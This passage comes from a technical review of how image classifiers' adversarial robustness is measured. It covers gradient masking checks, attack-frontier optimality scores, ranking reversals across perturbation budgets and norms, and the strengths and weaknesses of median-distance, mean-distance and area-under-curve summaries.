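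The median drift at 10 steps had a rank correlation of 0.811 with the loss in retention between 10 and 200 steps. The drift was 0.16 for DINO ViT-S/16 and 0.68 for ViT-B/16. It didn't predict the loss perfectly, since Swin-B, another transformer, had a higher drift than ViT-B/16 (0.94) but lost somewhat less retention (45.4 points). Many of the encoders are closely related. When Huang and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole families, the 95% interval for the correlation ran from 0.42 to 0.95. The correlation was 0.797 when any class could be the competitor, and 0.833 for the losses under the standard attack.

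Using drift to choose which models get the longer attack could save computation when there are many to test. Seventeen of the 42 encoders lost at least 20 points. If an evaluator could run the longer attack on only 11 encoders, choosing those with the highest drift would find 11 of the 17. Choosing those with the highest 10-step retention would find five, and choosing at random would find four or five.

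Drift can also identify individual pictures that are likely to fail under a longer attack. For five of the encoders, Huang and colleagues took pictures that had survived 200 steps and attacked them with 500. Among 478 pictures where a single step had done about what the gradient predicted and further steps had added little, none failed. Among 283 where the single step had fallen far short of the prediction and later steps had gained a lot, 79 failed.

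These encoders were undefended, and the ℓ2 budget was a twelfth of the 3.0 commonly used for ImageNet. Huang and colleagues tested four robust encoders separately, and none lost any retention between 10 and 200 steps, mostly because the correct class's lead was too large for an attack with such a small budget to overcome. It is still unknown whether drift predicts anything for defended models at the budgets where they start to fail.

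### Gradient masking

More steps help only if the gradient leads the attack toward perturbations that fool the model. In gradient masking, such perturbations exist within the budget, but the gradient doesn't lead to them. Suppose a model rounds every colour value to the nearest of 16 evenly spaced levels before classifying the picture. A tiny change to a value usually leaves its rounded version the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. If PGD starts from the clean picture, it therefore never changes the picture, and the model appears to keep its full clean accuracy. Yet the levels are only 17/255 apart, so an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can make nearly every value round to a neighbouring level.

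Carlini and colleagues describe several ways around such obstacles. For the rounding model, the attacker can round as usual when computing the scores, but compute the gradient as if rounding left its input unchanged. If a model adds random noise, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs. The attacker can also avoid using the target's gradients by attacking a similar model and transferring the perturbations, or by using a black-box attack. Adversarial training with a weak attack can mask gradients unintentionally, by producing a network whose gradients near each picture point in directions that don't help the attacker.

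Robustness curves allow some simple checks for masking and other failures of the search.

- **Accuracy shouldn't rise with the budget.** PGD failed this check in Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task.
- **Accuracy should reach zero when the budget is unlimited.** PGD started from the clean picture would fail this check on the rounding model, because its curve would stay at clean accuracy however large the budget became.
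- **Accuracy should level off as effort grows.** Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack does any better. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, they write, white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet generally settle within 100 or 1,000 steps, but they also cite a case that needed a million.

The data can also limit a model's robustness. In MNIST, the median ℓ2 distance from a digit to the nearest image with a different label is less than 9, so a claim that any defence achieves a median minimum adversarial distance larger than 9 must be wrong.

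An attack can pass the last check and still be useless. On the rounding model, accuracy under PGD stays constant from the first step because no step changes the picture. So it helps to compare attacks that fail for different reasons. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so the black-box attack should rarely succeed on a picture where the white-box attack fails.

The ADP ensemble fails this comparison in Dong and colleagues' results, with 12.2% accuracy under BIM but 2.4% under NATTACK, a black-box method. BIM must have missed a working perturbation for at least 9.8% of the images. The adversarially trained network's accuracy was nearly the same under the two attacks, at 48.3% and 48.6%.

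Black-box attacks can also make a model look more robust than it is, especially if the model behaves randomly. RSE, a defence that adds noise inside the network, scored 79.7% at 8/255 against NES, which used up to 20,000 queries per picture. NES estimates the gradient by comparing the model's outputs on slightly different inputs, and Dong and colleagues think the noise made those estimates useless. BIM, with gradients averaged over the noise, reduced the same model's accuracy to 23.5%.

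### The attack frontier

These checks can reveal that something is wrong, but they don't measure how much an attack is missing. A natural way to measure this is to compare the attack with the best result that any known attack achieves. Sheatsley and colleagues broke well-known attacks into interchangeable parts, such as the loss and the rule for taking steps, and recombined them into 576 attacks, 568 of them new. They plotted the lowest accuracy that any attack reached at each attack budget, and ranked attacks by the area between their accuracy curves and this lowest curve.

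The input-by-input minimum that Cinà and colleagues used in AttackBench is a tighter reference, and Scionis and colleagues call its curve the attack frontier. An attack's optimality is the share of the possible reduction in area that it achieves:

$$\text{optimality}=\frac{c\,\varepsilon_0-A}{c\,\varepsilon_0-A^*}$$

Here $c$ is clean accuracy, and $\varepsilon_0$ is the smallest budget at which the frontier reaches zero. $A$ is the area under the attack's curve up to $\varepsilon_0$, and $A^*$ is the area under the frontier over the same range. The product $c\,\varepsilon_0$ is the area under the attack's curve if the attack never succeeded.

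If Model A's distances of 0, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7 are also the best known distances, the frontier reaches zero at 7 and the area under it is 4.3. Clean accuracy is 90%, so an attack that always failed would leave an area of 6.3 up to that budget. An imperfect attack that records 0, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 8 and 7 leaves an area of 4.7 over the same range. Its optimality is (6.3 − 4.7)/(6.3 − 4.3), or 80%.

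Cinà and colleagues averaged this score over several models, under AttackBench's limit of 2,000 passes per picture. The best single attack on CIFAR-10 reached 97.6% under ℓ∞ but only 92.9% under ℓ2. The software mattered as much as the choice of attack. Under ℓ1, the original code for APGD scored 90.9%, while the version in ART, a popular library, scored 26%. ART's version restarts five times by default, which uses up the 2,000 passes before the search reaches the smaller budgets. If a paper reports only "APGD with 2,000 passes", readers can't tell whether the attack was strong or very poor.

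### Buying a closer estimate

Running every known attack on every new model would take too much computation, so Scionis and colleagues looked for combinations that come close to the frontier with fewer queries. They started from a pool of minimum-norm attacks, including versions with random restarts and versions aimed at each of nine likely wrong classes. Their algorithm begins with no attacks and repeatedly adds queries wherever they raise average optimality most per query. It stops at a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per picture. Each larger set contains the smaller one, so an evaluator can begin with 4,000 queries and extend the same run later.

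They chose the sets using 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others. These are the average optimality scores on the 13, with AutoAttack for comparison:

| Norm | AutoAttack | 4,000 queries | 8,000 queries | 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.6% | 98.9% |
| ℓ2 | 97.1% | 98.8% | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.5% | 99.6% |

The improvement over AutoAttack is convincing under ℓ2. On one ImageNet model, at the standard ℓ2 budget of 3.0, robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the 12,000-query set. Under ℓ∞, the difference is too small to mean much. AutoAttack's curve is an approximation from ten budgets, and the frontier comes from the same pool as the sets, so the sets are not penalized for missing a perturbation that only AutoAttack found. At the standard ℓ∞ budgets, AutoAttack gave the lower robust accuracy on eight of the 13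 models.

Even with an optimality of 99.6%, the measured curve can be more than 0.4% from the truth, because the frontier is only the best result from one pool of attacks. If all the attacks in the pool fail on a picture for the same reason, the frontier is too high and every attack looks better than it is. Gradient masking could cause this, since Scionis and colleagues' pool contains only white-box attacks that use gradients. They acknowledge that their method does not faithfully evaluate defences that mask gradients or contain steps with no usable gradient. AutoAttack has some protection against this because it includes the gradient-free Square Attack. The pool could also include black-box attacks, since the frontier requires only a distance for each picture.

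Because extra effort can only lower a curve, an evaluator can sometimes reject a model early. Suppose an established model has a curve from the 12,000-query set, and the evaluator attacks a new candidate with the 4,000-query set, using the same pictures and norm. If the candidate's curve is already below the established model's at every budget, the other 8,000 queries can't raise it, and the evaluator can stop after a third of the queries.

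Scionis and colleagues compare two CIFAR-10 networks under ℓ∞ attacks. The candidate, trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations together, had 36.0% robust accuracy at 8/255 after 4,000 queries. The established network, trained against ℓ∞ perturbations alone, still had 66.7% after 12,000 queries, and its robust accuracy curve was higher throughout.

The rule can only reject a candidate. If the candidate's curve is higher after 4,000 queries, or the two curves cross, the evaluator has to continue, because the candidate's curve may still fall. A rejection holds only for this set of attacks. The established model's curve is also an upper bound on its robust accuracy, and a new attack that works especially well on that model could lower its curve below the candidate's.

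## Why a single perturbation budget can rank models wrongly

When the robustness curves of two models cross, their ranking depends on the perturbation budget. Clean accuracy and robust accuracy at a single budget give only two points on each curve, so they can't show how the models compare at other budgets. For example, the two ten-input models have the same accuracy at budgets of 0 and 4 but differ at most others.

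### Advice that dates from 2013

The advice to plot the whole curve is older than most research on attacking image classifiers. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) attacked programs that detect malicious PDF files by counting keywords in the file's structure. Adding keywords to a PDF is easy, but removing them may corrupt the file, so the budget was the number of keywords added, from 0 to 50. At each budget they plotted the share of malicious files that a detector missed, with its threshold set to give false alarms on 0.5% of harmless files. The value at 0 is the ordinary test result. Linear detectors missed almost every malicious file after 5 to 10 added keywords, while some nonlinear ones got worse more slowly. Biggio and colleagues wanted designers to use these curves when choosing a detector.

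Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, called such a plot a security evaluation curve. They drew curves for two hypothetical classifiers, where the one with higher clean accuracy becomes less accurate than the other as the attack gets stronger. They also described a real robot vision system that recognises 28 kinds of object. One defence for it rejected inputs that looked unlike the training data. This defence caused extra mistakes on clean images, helped against small perturbations, and stopped working against larger ones. A test at any one budget would have shown only one of these three effects.

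Carlini and colleagues put the curve on their 2019 checklist, among the items that can invalidate a robustness claim if researchers get them wrong. They valued it mostly for catching broken attacks. Göpfert and colleagues argued for robustness curves the same year, and in 2020 Risse and colleagues proposed making them the standard tool for comparing classifiers.

Of the 22 papers in Risse and colleagues' review, 12 gave results for one perturbation budget and five for a handful. Only one of the other five measured complete robustness curves by experiment without relying on randomised models.

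There seems to be no newer count. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training* (2025) tests at four budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, and contrasts this with the many existing works that use only one, typically 8/255. According to *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), researchers who compare attacks rather than defences often use curves.

### Models that change places

Risse and colleagues compared five small CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, each trained with a different method. The table below shows robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, calculated from the errors they reported.

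| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| KW, a loss designed for provable robustness | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| MMR + AT, which adds a reward for wide margins to adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| MMR-UNIV, which rewards wide margins in several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Among the four robust methods, adversarial training has the lowest error at 1/255 (38%) and the highest at 8/255 (92%). Three papers that each used a different one of the three budgets would report three different rankings of these methods, and all three budgets are common in the literature.

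Adversarial training ranks last at 8/255 by only one point, so that ranking means little. Its shift relative to KW is much larger, from five points ahead at 1/255 to 19 points behind at 8/255. The networks are tiny by current standards, with two convolutional layers each. The attack was PGD with a software library's default settings, so a stronger attack might lower some of these figures more than others.

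A robustness curve never rises as the perturbation budget grows, so a few tests can sometimes show which of two models has higher robust accuracy over a whole range of budgets. KW has 27% robust accuracy at 8/255 and MMR-UNIV has 26% at 4/255, so KW's measured curve must be higher everywhere between those two budgets. When the test results don't determine the order in this way, the curves may cross any number of times between the tested budgets.

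Risse and colleagues proved that, for any two finite sets of perturbation budgets with no budget in common, there is a classification problem with two classifiers such that one has the lower error at every budget in the first set and the other has the lower error at every budget in the second.

Their construction needs only points on a line. Suppose the two sets are {1, 3} and {2, 4}. Classifier A separates the classes at −4, and classifier B separates them at +4. All inputs of the first class lie left of −4 and all inputs of the second lie right of +4, so both classifiers have perfect clean accuracy. With a budget of at most 4, an attacker can push the left-hand inputs over A's boundary but not B's, and the right-hand inputs over B's boundary but not A's. A's robust accuracy at these budgets therefore depends only on where we place the left-hand inputs, and B's only on where we place the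 right-hand inputs, so we can set the two curves independently.

Put one input at −4.5, two at −6.5 and two at −8.5 on the left, and two at 5.5 and two at 7.5 on the right. These are the numbers of inputs, out of nine, that survive an attack:

| Budget | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 2 | 8 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 |

Model B has higher robust accuracy at budgets 1 and 3, and model A does at budgets 2 and 4. The lead can alternate over a longer list of budgets if we add more inputs. This example shows that the curves can cross repeatedly, but not how often those of real networks do.

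Real crossings often occur because developers train for different budgets. *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) describes networks trained at budgets from 0 to 12 levels, with similar clean accuracies of around 85%. At each test budget, the network with the lowest error had been trained at a somewhat larger budget, but training at the largest budget did not give the best results against smaller attacks. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (2023) reports the same kind of tradeoff for ResNet-50 networks under ℓ2, where training against larger perturbations somewhat lowered accuracy against smaller ones.

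The robust accuracy curves of two models trained with the same perturbation budget do not always cross. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) compares TRADES with a newer method, ARoW, on ResNet-18 networks trained at 8/255. ARoW had the higher accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 (69.0% against 67.2%), at 8/255 (50.4% against 49.1%) and at every other budget tested, so any one of these budgets would have ranked the two methods correctly.

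### A bend at the training budget

Training for one budget can also affect the shape of a single curve. If a curve becomes steeper just after some budget, fewer inputs have minimum adversarial distances just below that budget than just above it. Risse and colleagues plotted curves for MMR + AT networks on four datasets. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the slope changed at about 0.1, the ℓ∞ budget used in training.

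They suggest this could be a sign of overfitting to the budget. Adversarial training penalises the network for mistakes within the budget but does not directly reward it for keeping the decision boundary farther away. The easiest solution may be to push the boundary just past the budget for as many training inputs as possible.

Suppose a model trained at 8/255 correctly classifies 55 of 100 pictures under attack at that budget, but only 25 at 10/255. A second model correctly classifies 50 at 8/255 and 40 at 10/255. The first model leads by five points at 8/255 and trails by 15 at 10/255, though a person would hardly notice the difference between the two budgets.

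*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a study of three Fashion-MNIST models, concludes that robustness does not transfer across budgets and attributes this to the mismatch between training and test. A single-budget benchmark is unlikely to reveal this problem because it usually tests at the budget developers train for.

The evidence for overfitting is only suggestive, because the bend appeared on two of four datasets and the distances could cluster there for another reason. A good test would be to train the same network at several budgets and see whether the bend moves with the budget.

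### How far the ranks move

Scionis and colleagues made the largest comparison so far, using AutoAttack to rank 20 robust CIFAR-10 models and 10 robust ImageNet models at ten budgets per norm. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 models moved at least five places over the range of budgets. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, all 10 moved at least two places.

Scionis and colleagues count the places models move, not the differences in accuracy behind those moves, so their counts can't separate real reversals from shuffling among near-ties. A model can move several places when scores hardly change. At the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the top 17 CIFAR-10 models score between 58.4% and 77.1%, so neighbours in the ranking are 1.2 points apart on average. Five models in the middle lie within 1.6 points of one another. Each score comes from 1,000 images and has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a model could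 move four places within that group through sampling error alone. Scores also bunch together at very large budgets, where every model's accuracy is close to zero.

Their other results include each model's score at the standard budget and a measure based on the area under its whole curve, for CIFAR-10 models labeled C1 to C20 and ImageNet models labeled I1 to I10. If one model scores clearly lower than another at the standard budget but has a larger area, it must score clearly higher at some other budget.

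Under ℓ2 perturbations on CIFAR-10, rankings reverse even between models that are not nearly tied at a single budget. C19, trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, ranks fourth at a budget of 0.5, with 71.1% robust accuracy. C8, trained against ℓ1 perturbations, ranks 14th, with 62.2%. Yet the area under C8's curve of robust accuracy against budget is 24% larger than C19's, which puts C8 third by area. C9, trained against three norms together, is 12 points behind C19 at 0.5 but overtakes it at larger budgets and ends with a slightly larger area.

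There is much less evidence of misranking under ℓ∞. Scionis and colleagues show just one ℓ∞ pair, I1 and I3 on ImageNet, whose order reverses only beyond the standard budget. I3 leads I1 by 8.7 points at 4/255, but the areas under their curves differ by about 1%. On CIFAR-10, sorting by area gives almost the same order as sorting by robust accuracy at 8/255. C6 rises from third to first, C17 and C20 swap fourth and fifth place, and the other models keep their places apart from ties.

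One pair is probably an undercount, though. At 4/255, I3 ranks first among the ten ImageNet models, but it leads I9 by just one image in 1,000. By area, I3 ranks fourth, and I9's area is 12% larger, which is hard to explain unless I9 also leads I3 at budgets above 4/255. A leaderboard at 4/255 would therefore put I3 first because of one image, despite I9's much larger advantage by area.

The models' training explains much of the contrast between the norms. Only four of the 20 CIFAR-10 models were trained against ℓ2 perturbations alone. At a budget of 0.5 they rank C11, C2, C13, C5. Ranking them by area only swaps C2 and C13, which are 0.1 points apart at 0.5. The large rank changes under ℓ2 come from comparing these four models with others trained for different norms. For models trained against the same norm, one budget gives a fairly good ranking in these data, with the top of the ImageNet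 table as the main exception.

### A different norm, a different order

Choosing a budget also means choosing a norm, which can change the ranking even more. The next table shows where six of 20 CIFAR-10 models place when Scionis and colleagues rank them by area, so that the ranking doesn't depend on a single budget.

| Model | Trained against | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | ℓ∞ | 13th | 14th | 16th | 1st |
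| C8 | ℓ1 | 3rd | 1st | 3rd | 16th |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 2nd | 3rd | 7th | 15th |
| C10 | ℓ∞ | 19th | 16th | 13th | 9th |
| C11 | ℓ2 | 5th | 2nd | 1st | 12th |
| C16 | ℓ0 | 1st | 18th | 18th | 18th |

C6 ranks first under ℓ∞ but in the bottom half under every other norm. C10 and C11 are both ResNet-18 networks from the same research group, but C11, the one trained against ℓ2, ranks higher under three of the four norms. C9 was trained against several norms at once but is not strong under every norm.

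The ImageNet models' rankings were more consistent across norms. All ten models were trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, and three of them (I4, I9 and I10) were among the top four under every norm. Changing the norm therefore doesn't always change the ranking much, but the CIFAR-10 results show that a ranking under one norm may not hold under another.

Even two linear classifiers can swap ranks when the norm changes. Göpfert and colleagues proved that switching norms only rescales a linear classifier's robustness curve along the budget axis, but the scaling factor depends on the weights, so it can differ between classifiers. Suppose a classifier has 100 weights of 0.1 each and gives an input a score of 1. The input's distance to the decision boundary is 1 in ℓ2 and 0.1 in ℓ∞. A second classifier has a single nonzero weight of 1 and gives the same input a score of 0.5, so both distances are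 0.5. On this input, the first classifier is more robust than the second under ℓ2 but less robust under ℓ∞.

When the decision boundary is curved, the choice of norm can also change the shape of the robust accuracy curve. Göpfert and colleagues placed points at an ℓ2 distance of exactly 1 from a parabola. Under ℓ2, every point fails at the same budget, so the curve drops in one step. Under ℓ1 and ℓ∞, the same points lie at various distances from the parabola, so the curve drops in several steps.

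### The case for a fixed budget

Croce and colleagues built RobustBench around fixed budgets so that people could compare results. Every model on a leaderboard faces the same attack at the same budget, and the test uses the kind of perturbation the model trained against. Earlier collections were less consistent. *RoBIC* (2021) criticizes RobustML, a website that gathered robustness claims, because its budgets varied even within the site.

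A fixed budget also makes clear what would refute a claim of robustness. Without a threat model, Carlini and colleagues write, such a claim is often either impossible or trivial to refute. If a developer claims robustness up to an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, only an attack within that budget refutes the claim. They also consider it meaningless to compare an ℓ∞ defence with an ℓ0 defence. Croce and colleagues repeat similar objections to an older benchmark, DEEPSEC, which tested models outside the threat models they were trained for and used excessively large perturbations.

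By that standard, C6's 16th place under ℓ2 is not a failure, because its developers trained it for a different norm. The standard is fair for judging a training method but less useful for choosing a model to deploy, because a real attacker has no reason to use only the norm in the developer's paper.

The computation needed for curves used to be another strong argument for reporting a single budget, and Risse and colleagues listed it as a limitation of their proposal. The argument is weaker now that minimum-norm attacks can produce a complete curve with 12,000 queries per image, since AutoAttack can use more than 6,000 at a single budget.

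A leaderboard could publish the whole curve and still sort models by their score at 8/255, which is one point on it. Whether 8/255 is the right budget for ranking them is still disputed. *RoBIC* calls such budgets arbitrary, and 6/255 would also meet Croce and colleagues' requirement that the true label stay the same. The three best CIFAR-10 models in Scionis and colleagues' ℓ∞ comparison are only 1.3 points apart at 8/255, so the choice between two equally defensible budgets could decide which of them ranks first.

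## Choosing the range of budgets and summarising the curve

Drawing a robustness curve requires choosing the smallest and largest attack budgets to include. Summarising the curve as a single number also requires choosing how much weight to give each budget. Either choice can change which model ranks highest.

### Where to start and how closely to space the budgets

The curve should start at a budget of zero, where it shows clean accuracy, because a fragile model can lose most of its accuracy at budgets just above zero. *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (2026) summarises robustness by the area under the curve for ℓ∞ budgets from 0.05 to 0.35. The lowest of these is almost 13/255, so the area excludes the budgets researchers usually use to compare CIFAR-10 models.

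Budgets should also be close together wherever accuracy is falling. Suppose an evaluator tests models A and B from the ten-input example only at 0 and 4/255, and joins the two points with a straight line. Both models get the same line, which falls from 90% to 50% and has an area of 2.8 under it (with budgets in units of 1/255). The true areas up to 4/255 are 3.4 for A and 2.6 for B. A minimum-norm attack avoids this problem because it records a distance for every input. For a grid of budgets, *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* recommends ℓ2 steps of 0.1 or less, and finer steps wherever the plotted curve has a bump.

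### Why the curve should reach zero accuracy

Carlini and colleagues advise extending the budget axis until the model gets every input wrong. This is mainly a check on the attack. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture the same plain grey, so robust accuracy can't be above 10% on ten equally common classes. If the measured figure is higher, the attack has failed to find some adversarial inputs within the budget.

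In an extreme case from *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), one network had 0% accuracy under attack at 64/255 but 45.3% at 255/255, where the attacker can replace the whole image. The attack must have failed at the larger budget, and an evaluator who tested only there would have thought the network fairly robust.

The one exception to the rule that curves end at zero is a classifier that gives the same answer to every input, because it labels one class correctly at every budget.

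### How large a perturbation leaves the true class unchanged

When a robust accuracy curve runs to zero, only the part at budgets too small to change an input's true class measures robustness. At larger budgets, an attacker might turn a handwritten 3 into something that everybody reads as an 8. A model that answers "8" is then right, but the formula for robust accuracy counts it as wrong. An evaluator therefore needs a rough idea of the largest budget that leaves the true class unchanged.

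Risse and colleagues propose to read the scale off the data. They measured the distance from each picture to the nearest picture of another class, after removing duplicates and corrupted pictures. These are the smallest ℓ∞ distances they found, with half of each distance alongside:

| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes | Half of it |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.36 | 0.18 |
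| CIFAR-10 | 0.27 | 0.135 (34/255) |
| German traffic signs | 0.07 | 0.035 (9/255) |

They conclude that robustness at a budget of 0.3 is a reasonable expectation on MNIST but impossible on the traffic signs. For CIFAR-10, they write that any classifier must trade accuracy against robustness once the budget reaches about 0.25, the point at which an attacker can start to turn pictures of one class into pictures of another.

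That limit is about twice as high as it should be. If two pictures of different classes are 0.27 apart, the picture halfway between them is within 0.135 of both, so any label a classifier gives it is wrong for at least one of the two. This is why Yang and colleagues guarantee a perfect classifier only up to half the distance between classes. By that standard, the usual budget of 8/255 is only just inside the limit for the traffic signs.

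The smallest distance also depends on the number of images compared. Risse and colleagues used 10,000 from CIFAR-10, while Yang and colleagues' lower figure of 0.212 comes from the whole training set. Adding more images could lower the figure further but not raise it. The distance gives an upper limit but does not predict robust accuracy, since Ding and colleagues found that robust accuracy can differ between datasets with equal distances between classes.

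An attack can change a picture's true class at a budget much smaller than the distance to its nearest neighbour in the dataset. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* estimates that at 8/255, about 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures no longer fit their original label, so people would score about 90% on them. The human study was small, and the pictures came from attacks on a single, very robust model. Attacks on robust networks fool people more often than attacks on ordinary ones, so outdated labels probably lower the scores of the most robust models the most. Despite the study's limits, its estimate suggests there is no sharp budget below which every label stays correct.

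### What people notice

A visible perturbation may leave the class of an input unchanged. For example, people can often still read MNIST digits under ℓ∞ noise of 0.3, according to Carlini and colleagues. Researchers often justify a budget by saying that people can't see the perturbation, but this doesn't test whether larger perturbations would change the class. Visibility matters when somebody looks at the inputs and could raise an alarm.

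An ℓp norm is a poor measure of how visible a change is. It overstates harmless changes such as a slight rotation, and *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) notes that two pictures can also be close in such a norm without looking alike. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of removing a few important edges, which is a small change in the norm but can greatly alter what people see.

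Human studies disagree about how large a perturbation can be before people notice it. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, people were bad at spotting small perturbations but easily noticed those at 8/255. *Busting the Paper Ballot* reports that perturbations were imperceptible up to 8/255 and became noticeable at 16/255.

How visible a perturbation is depends on the attack method as well as the budget. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten people each saw 40 pictures, ten from each of four attacks with the same ℓ∞ budget of 16 levels. The researchers told them that half the pictures were perturbed and asked them to pick out those 20. They picked 84% of the pictures from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. All 40 were in fact perturbed, so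 these rates had to average 50%. They show which attacks are easier to see, but not how often people would notice them in ordinary use.

Some researchers limit the attacker with a learned distance instead of an ℓp norm. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses LPIPS, which compares the internal values a neural network computes for two pictures, with weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. LPIPS can also help readers interpret an ordinary budget. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports an average LPIPS distance of 0.067 for attacks at 8/255, compared with 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing the picture, and 0.006 for saving it again as a high-quality JPEG. In *RAID* (2025), a collection of attacked pictures for testing detectors of AI-generated images, the average rose from 0.09 at 8/255 to 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255.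 *RAID* also notes that a low LPIPS distance doesn't prove that people can't see the change.

### Median and mean distance

Carlini and colleagues call the mean or median distance to an adversarial example the most useful single number for an attack without a size limit. The median is the budget at which half the inputs have failed. It is 4.5 for model A, halfway between the fifth and sixth distances (4 and 5), and 5.5 for model B, halfway between 2 and 9.

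The median is easy to understand, and a few failed attacks hardly affect it. But it can be very unstable when the curve has a flat stretch near 50%. None of B's inputs has a distance between 2 and 9. If the input at 9 had a distance of 2 instead, B's median would drop from 5.5 to 2. Leaving out the one clean input that B misclassifies would raise the median to 9. The median also does not reflect the distances of the inputs that fail first, and it is zero for any model with less than 50% clean accuracy.

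The mean distance is 4.3 for A and 6.1 for B. The mean uses every input, but a few very large distances can dominate it. If B's largest distance were 33 instead of 13, its mean would rise to 8.1, but its robust accuracy at budgets below 13 would not change. If the attack failed on one input and the evaluator recorded that distance as infinite, the mean would be infinite, so the evaluator has to cap the distances and state the cap.

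This weakness has misled research on certified robustness. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, examined the mean of the radii that randomised smoothing guarantees, with wrongly classified inputs counted as zero. They compared two classifiers on a task with two equally common classes. One always gives the same answer, so it is right on half the inputs and no perturbation can change that. The other is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every input. With noise of standard deviation 1 and 99.9% confidence, the average radius depends on how many noisy copies the evaluator samples:

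| Noisy copies per input | Always the same answer | Right on 90% of copies |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

Beyond 200 copies the useless classifier always wins, and its average grows without limit.

The same preference for easy inputs appears in real training methods. Sun and colleagues found that methods with a higher average radius than plain training on noisy pictures consistently did worse on hard inputs. They then removed hard pictures from the training set, gave easy ones more weight, and reached the best average radius yet on CIFAR-10. Of 13 papers they reviewed, seven claimed a state-of-the-art result from this average without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

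They want researchers to stop using the average radius. Part of their argument applies only to smoothing, where the certified radius rises very steeply as the share of noisy copies classified correctly approaches 100%. But the mean distance found by attacks can also increase while the most vulnerable inputs become easier to attack, as the comparison of A and B shows.

### Area under the curve

The area under the complete curve is the same number as the mean distance. An input with distance r adds 1/N to the curve's height from 0 up to r, so it adds r/N to the area. If the range stops at a budget M, every distance above M counts as M:

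$$\int_0^{M}\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min(r_i,M)$$

A cap prevents a few very robust inputs from dominating the result, but the choice of cap can decide the ranking.

| Range of budgets (in 1/255) | Area, model A | Area, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 0 to 4 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| 0 to 7 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| 0 to 8 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| 0 to 13 | 4.3 | 6.1 |

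Model A scores higher for every range that ends between 1/255 and 7.4/255, and model B scores higher for every longer range. An evaluator who stops at 7/255 and another who stops at 8/255 would therefore recommend different models. The evaluator should choose the largest budget before seeing the results, based on the data or the intended use. The evaluator can still run the attack until accuracy reaches zero as a check, even if the score uses only part of the curve.

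Dividing the area by the length of the range gives the average robust accuracy over that range, which is easier to interpret. Up to 4/255, this average is 85% for A and 65% for B.

### Dividing by clean accuracy

A model with higher clean accuracy starts its curve higher, which can give it a larger area even if it loses accuracy faster. Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, correct for this by dividing by the accuracy at the start of the range:

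$$R=\frac{1}{f(\varepsilon_0)\,(\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_0)}\int_{\varepsilon_0}^{\varepsilon_1}f(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

Here f(ε) is the accuracy under attack, and the range runs from ε₀ to ε₁. R is 1 for a model that loses no accuracy, and if the range starts at zero, R is the average retention.

The correction helps when the question is how fast accuracy falls on tasks of unequal difficulty. Kunhardt and colleagues compared networks trained on MNIST, where a ResNet-50 reached about 99% clean accuracy, with networks trained on CIFAR-10, where it reached about 80%. The MNIST networks were more robust even after the correction. They then blended each digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph and trained some networks to name the digit and others to name the object. After the first round of training, the networks that named the digit were consistently more robust, although both groups saw the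 same kind of picture.

Kunhardt and colleagues used only FGSM, with budgets up to 0.3. That is almost ten times the usual 8/255, at which undefended CIFAR-10 networks already fail, so much of the measured area under the curve probably reflects FGSM's failure to find adversarial examples. Some of their CIFAR-10 curves rise again at large budgets. They warn against comparing tasks with different numbers of classes, because guessing is right half the time with two classes and a tenth of the time with ten. This difference matters most when the attack is weak, since a strong attack can push accuracy below the level of guessing.

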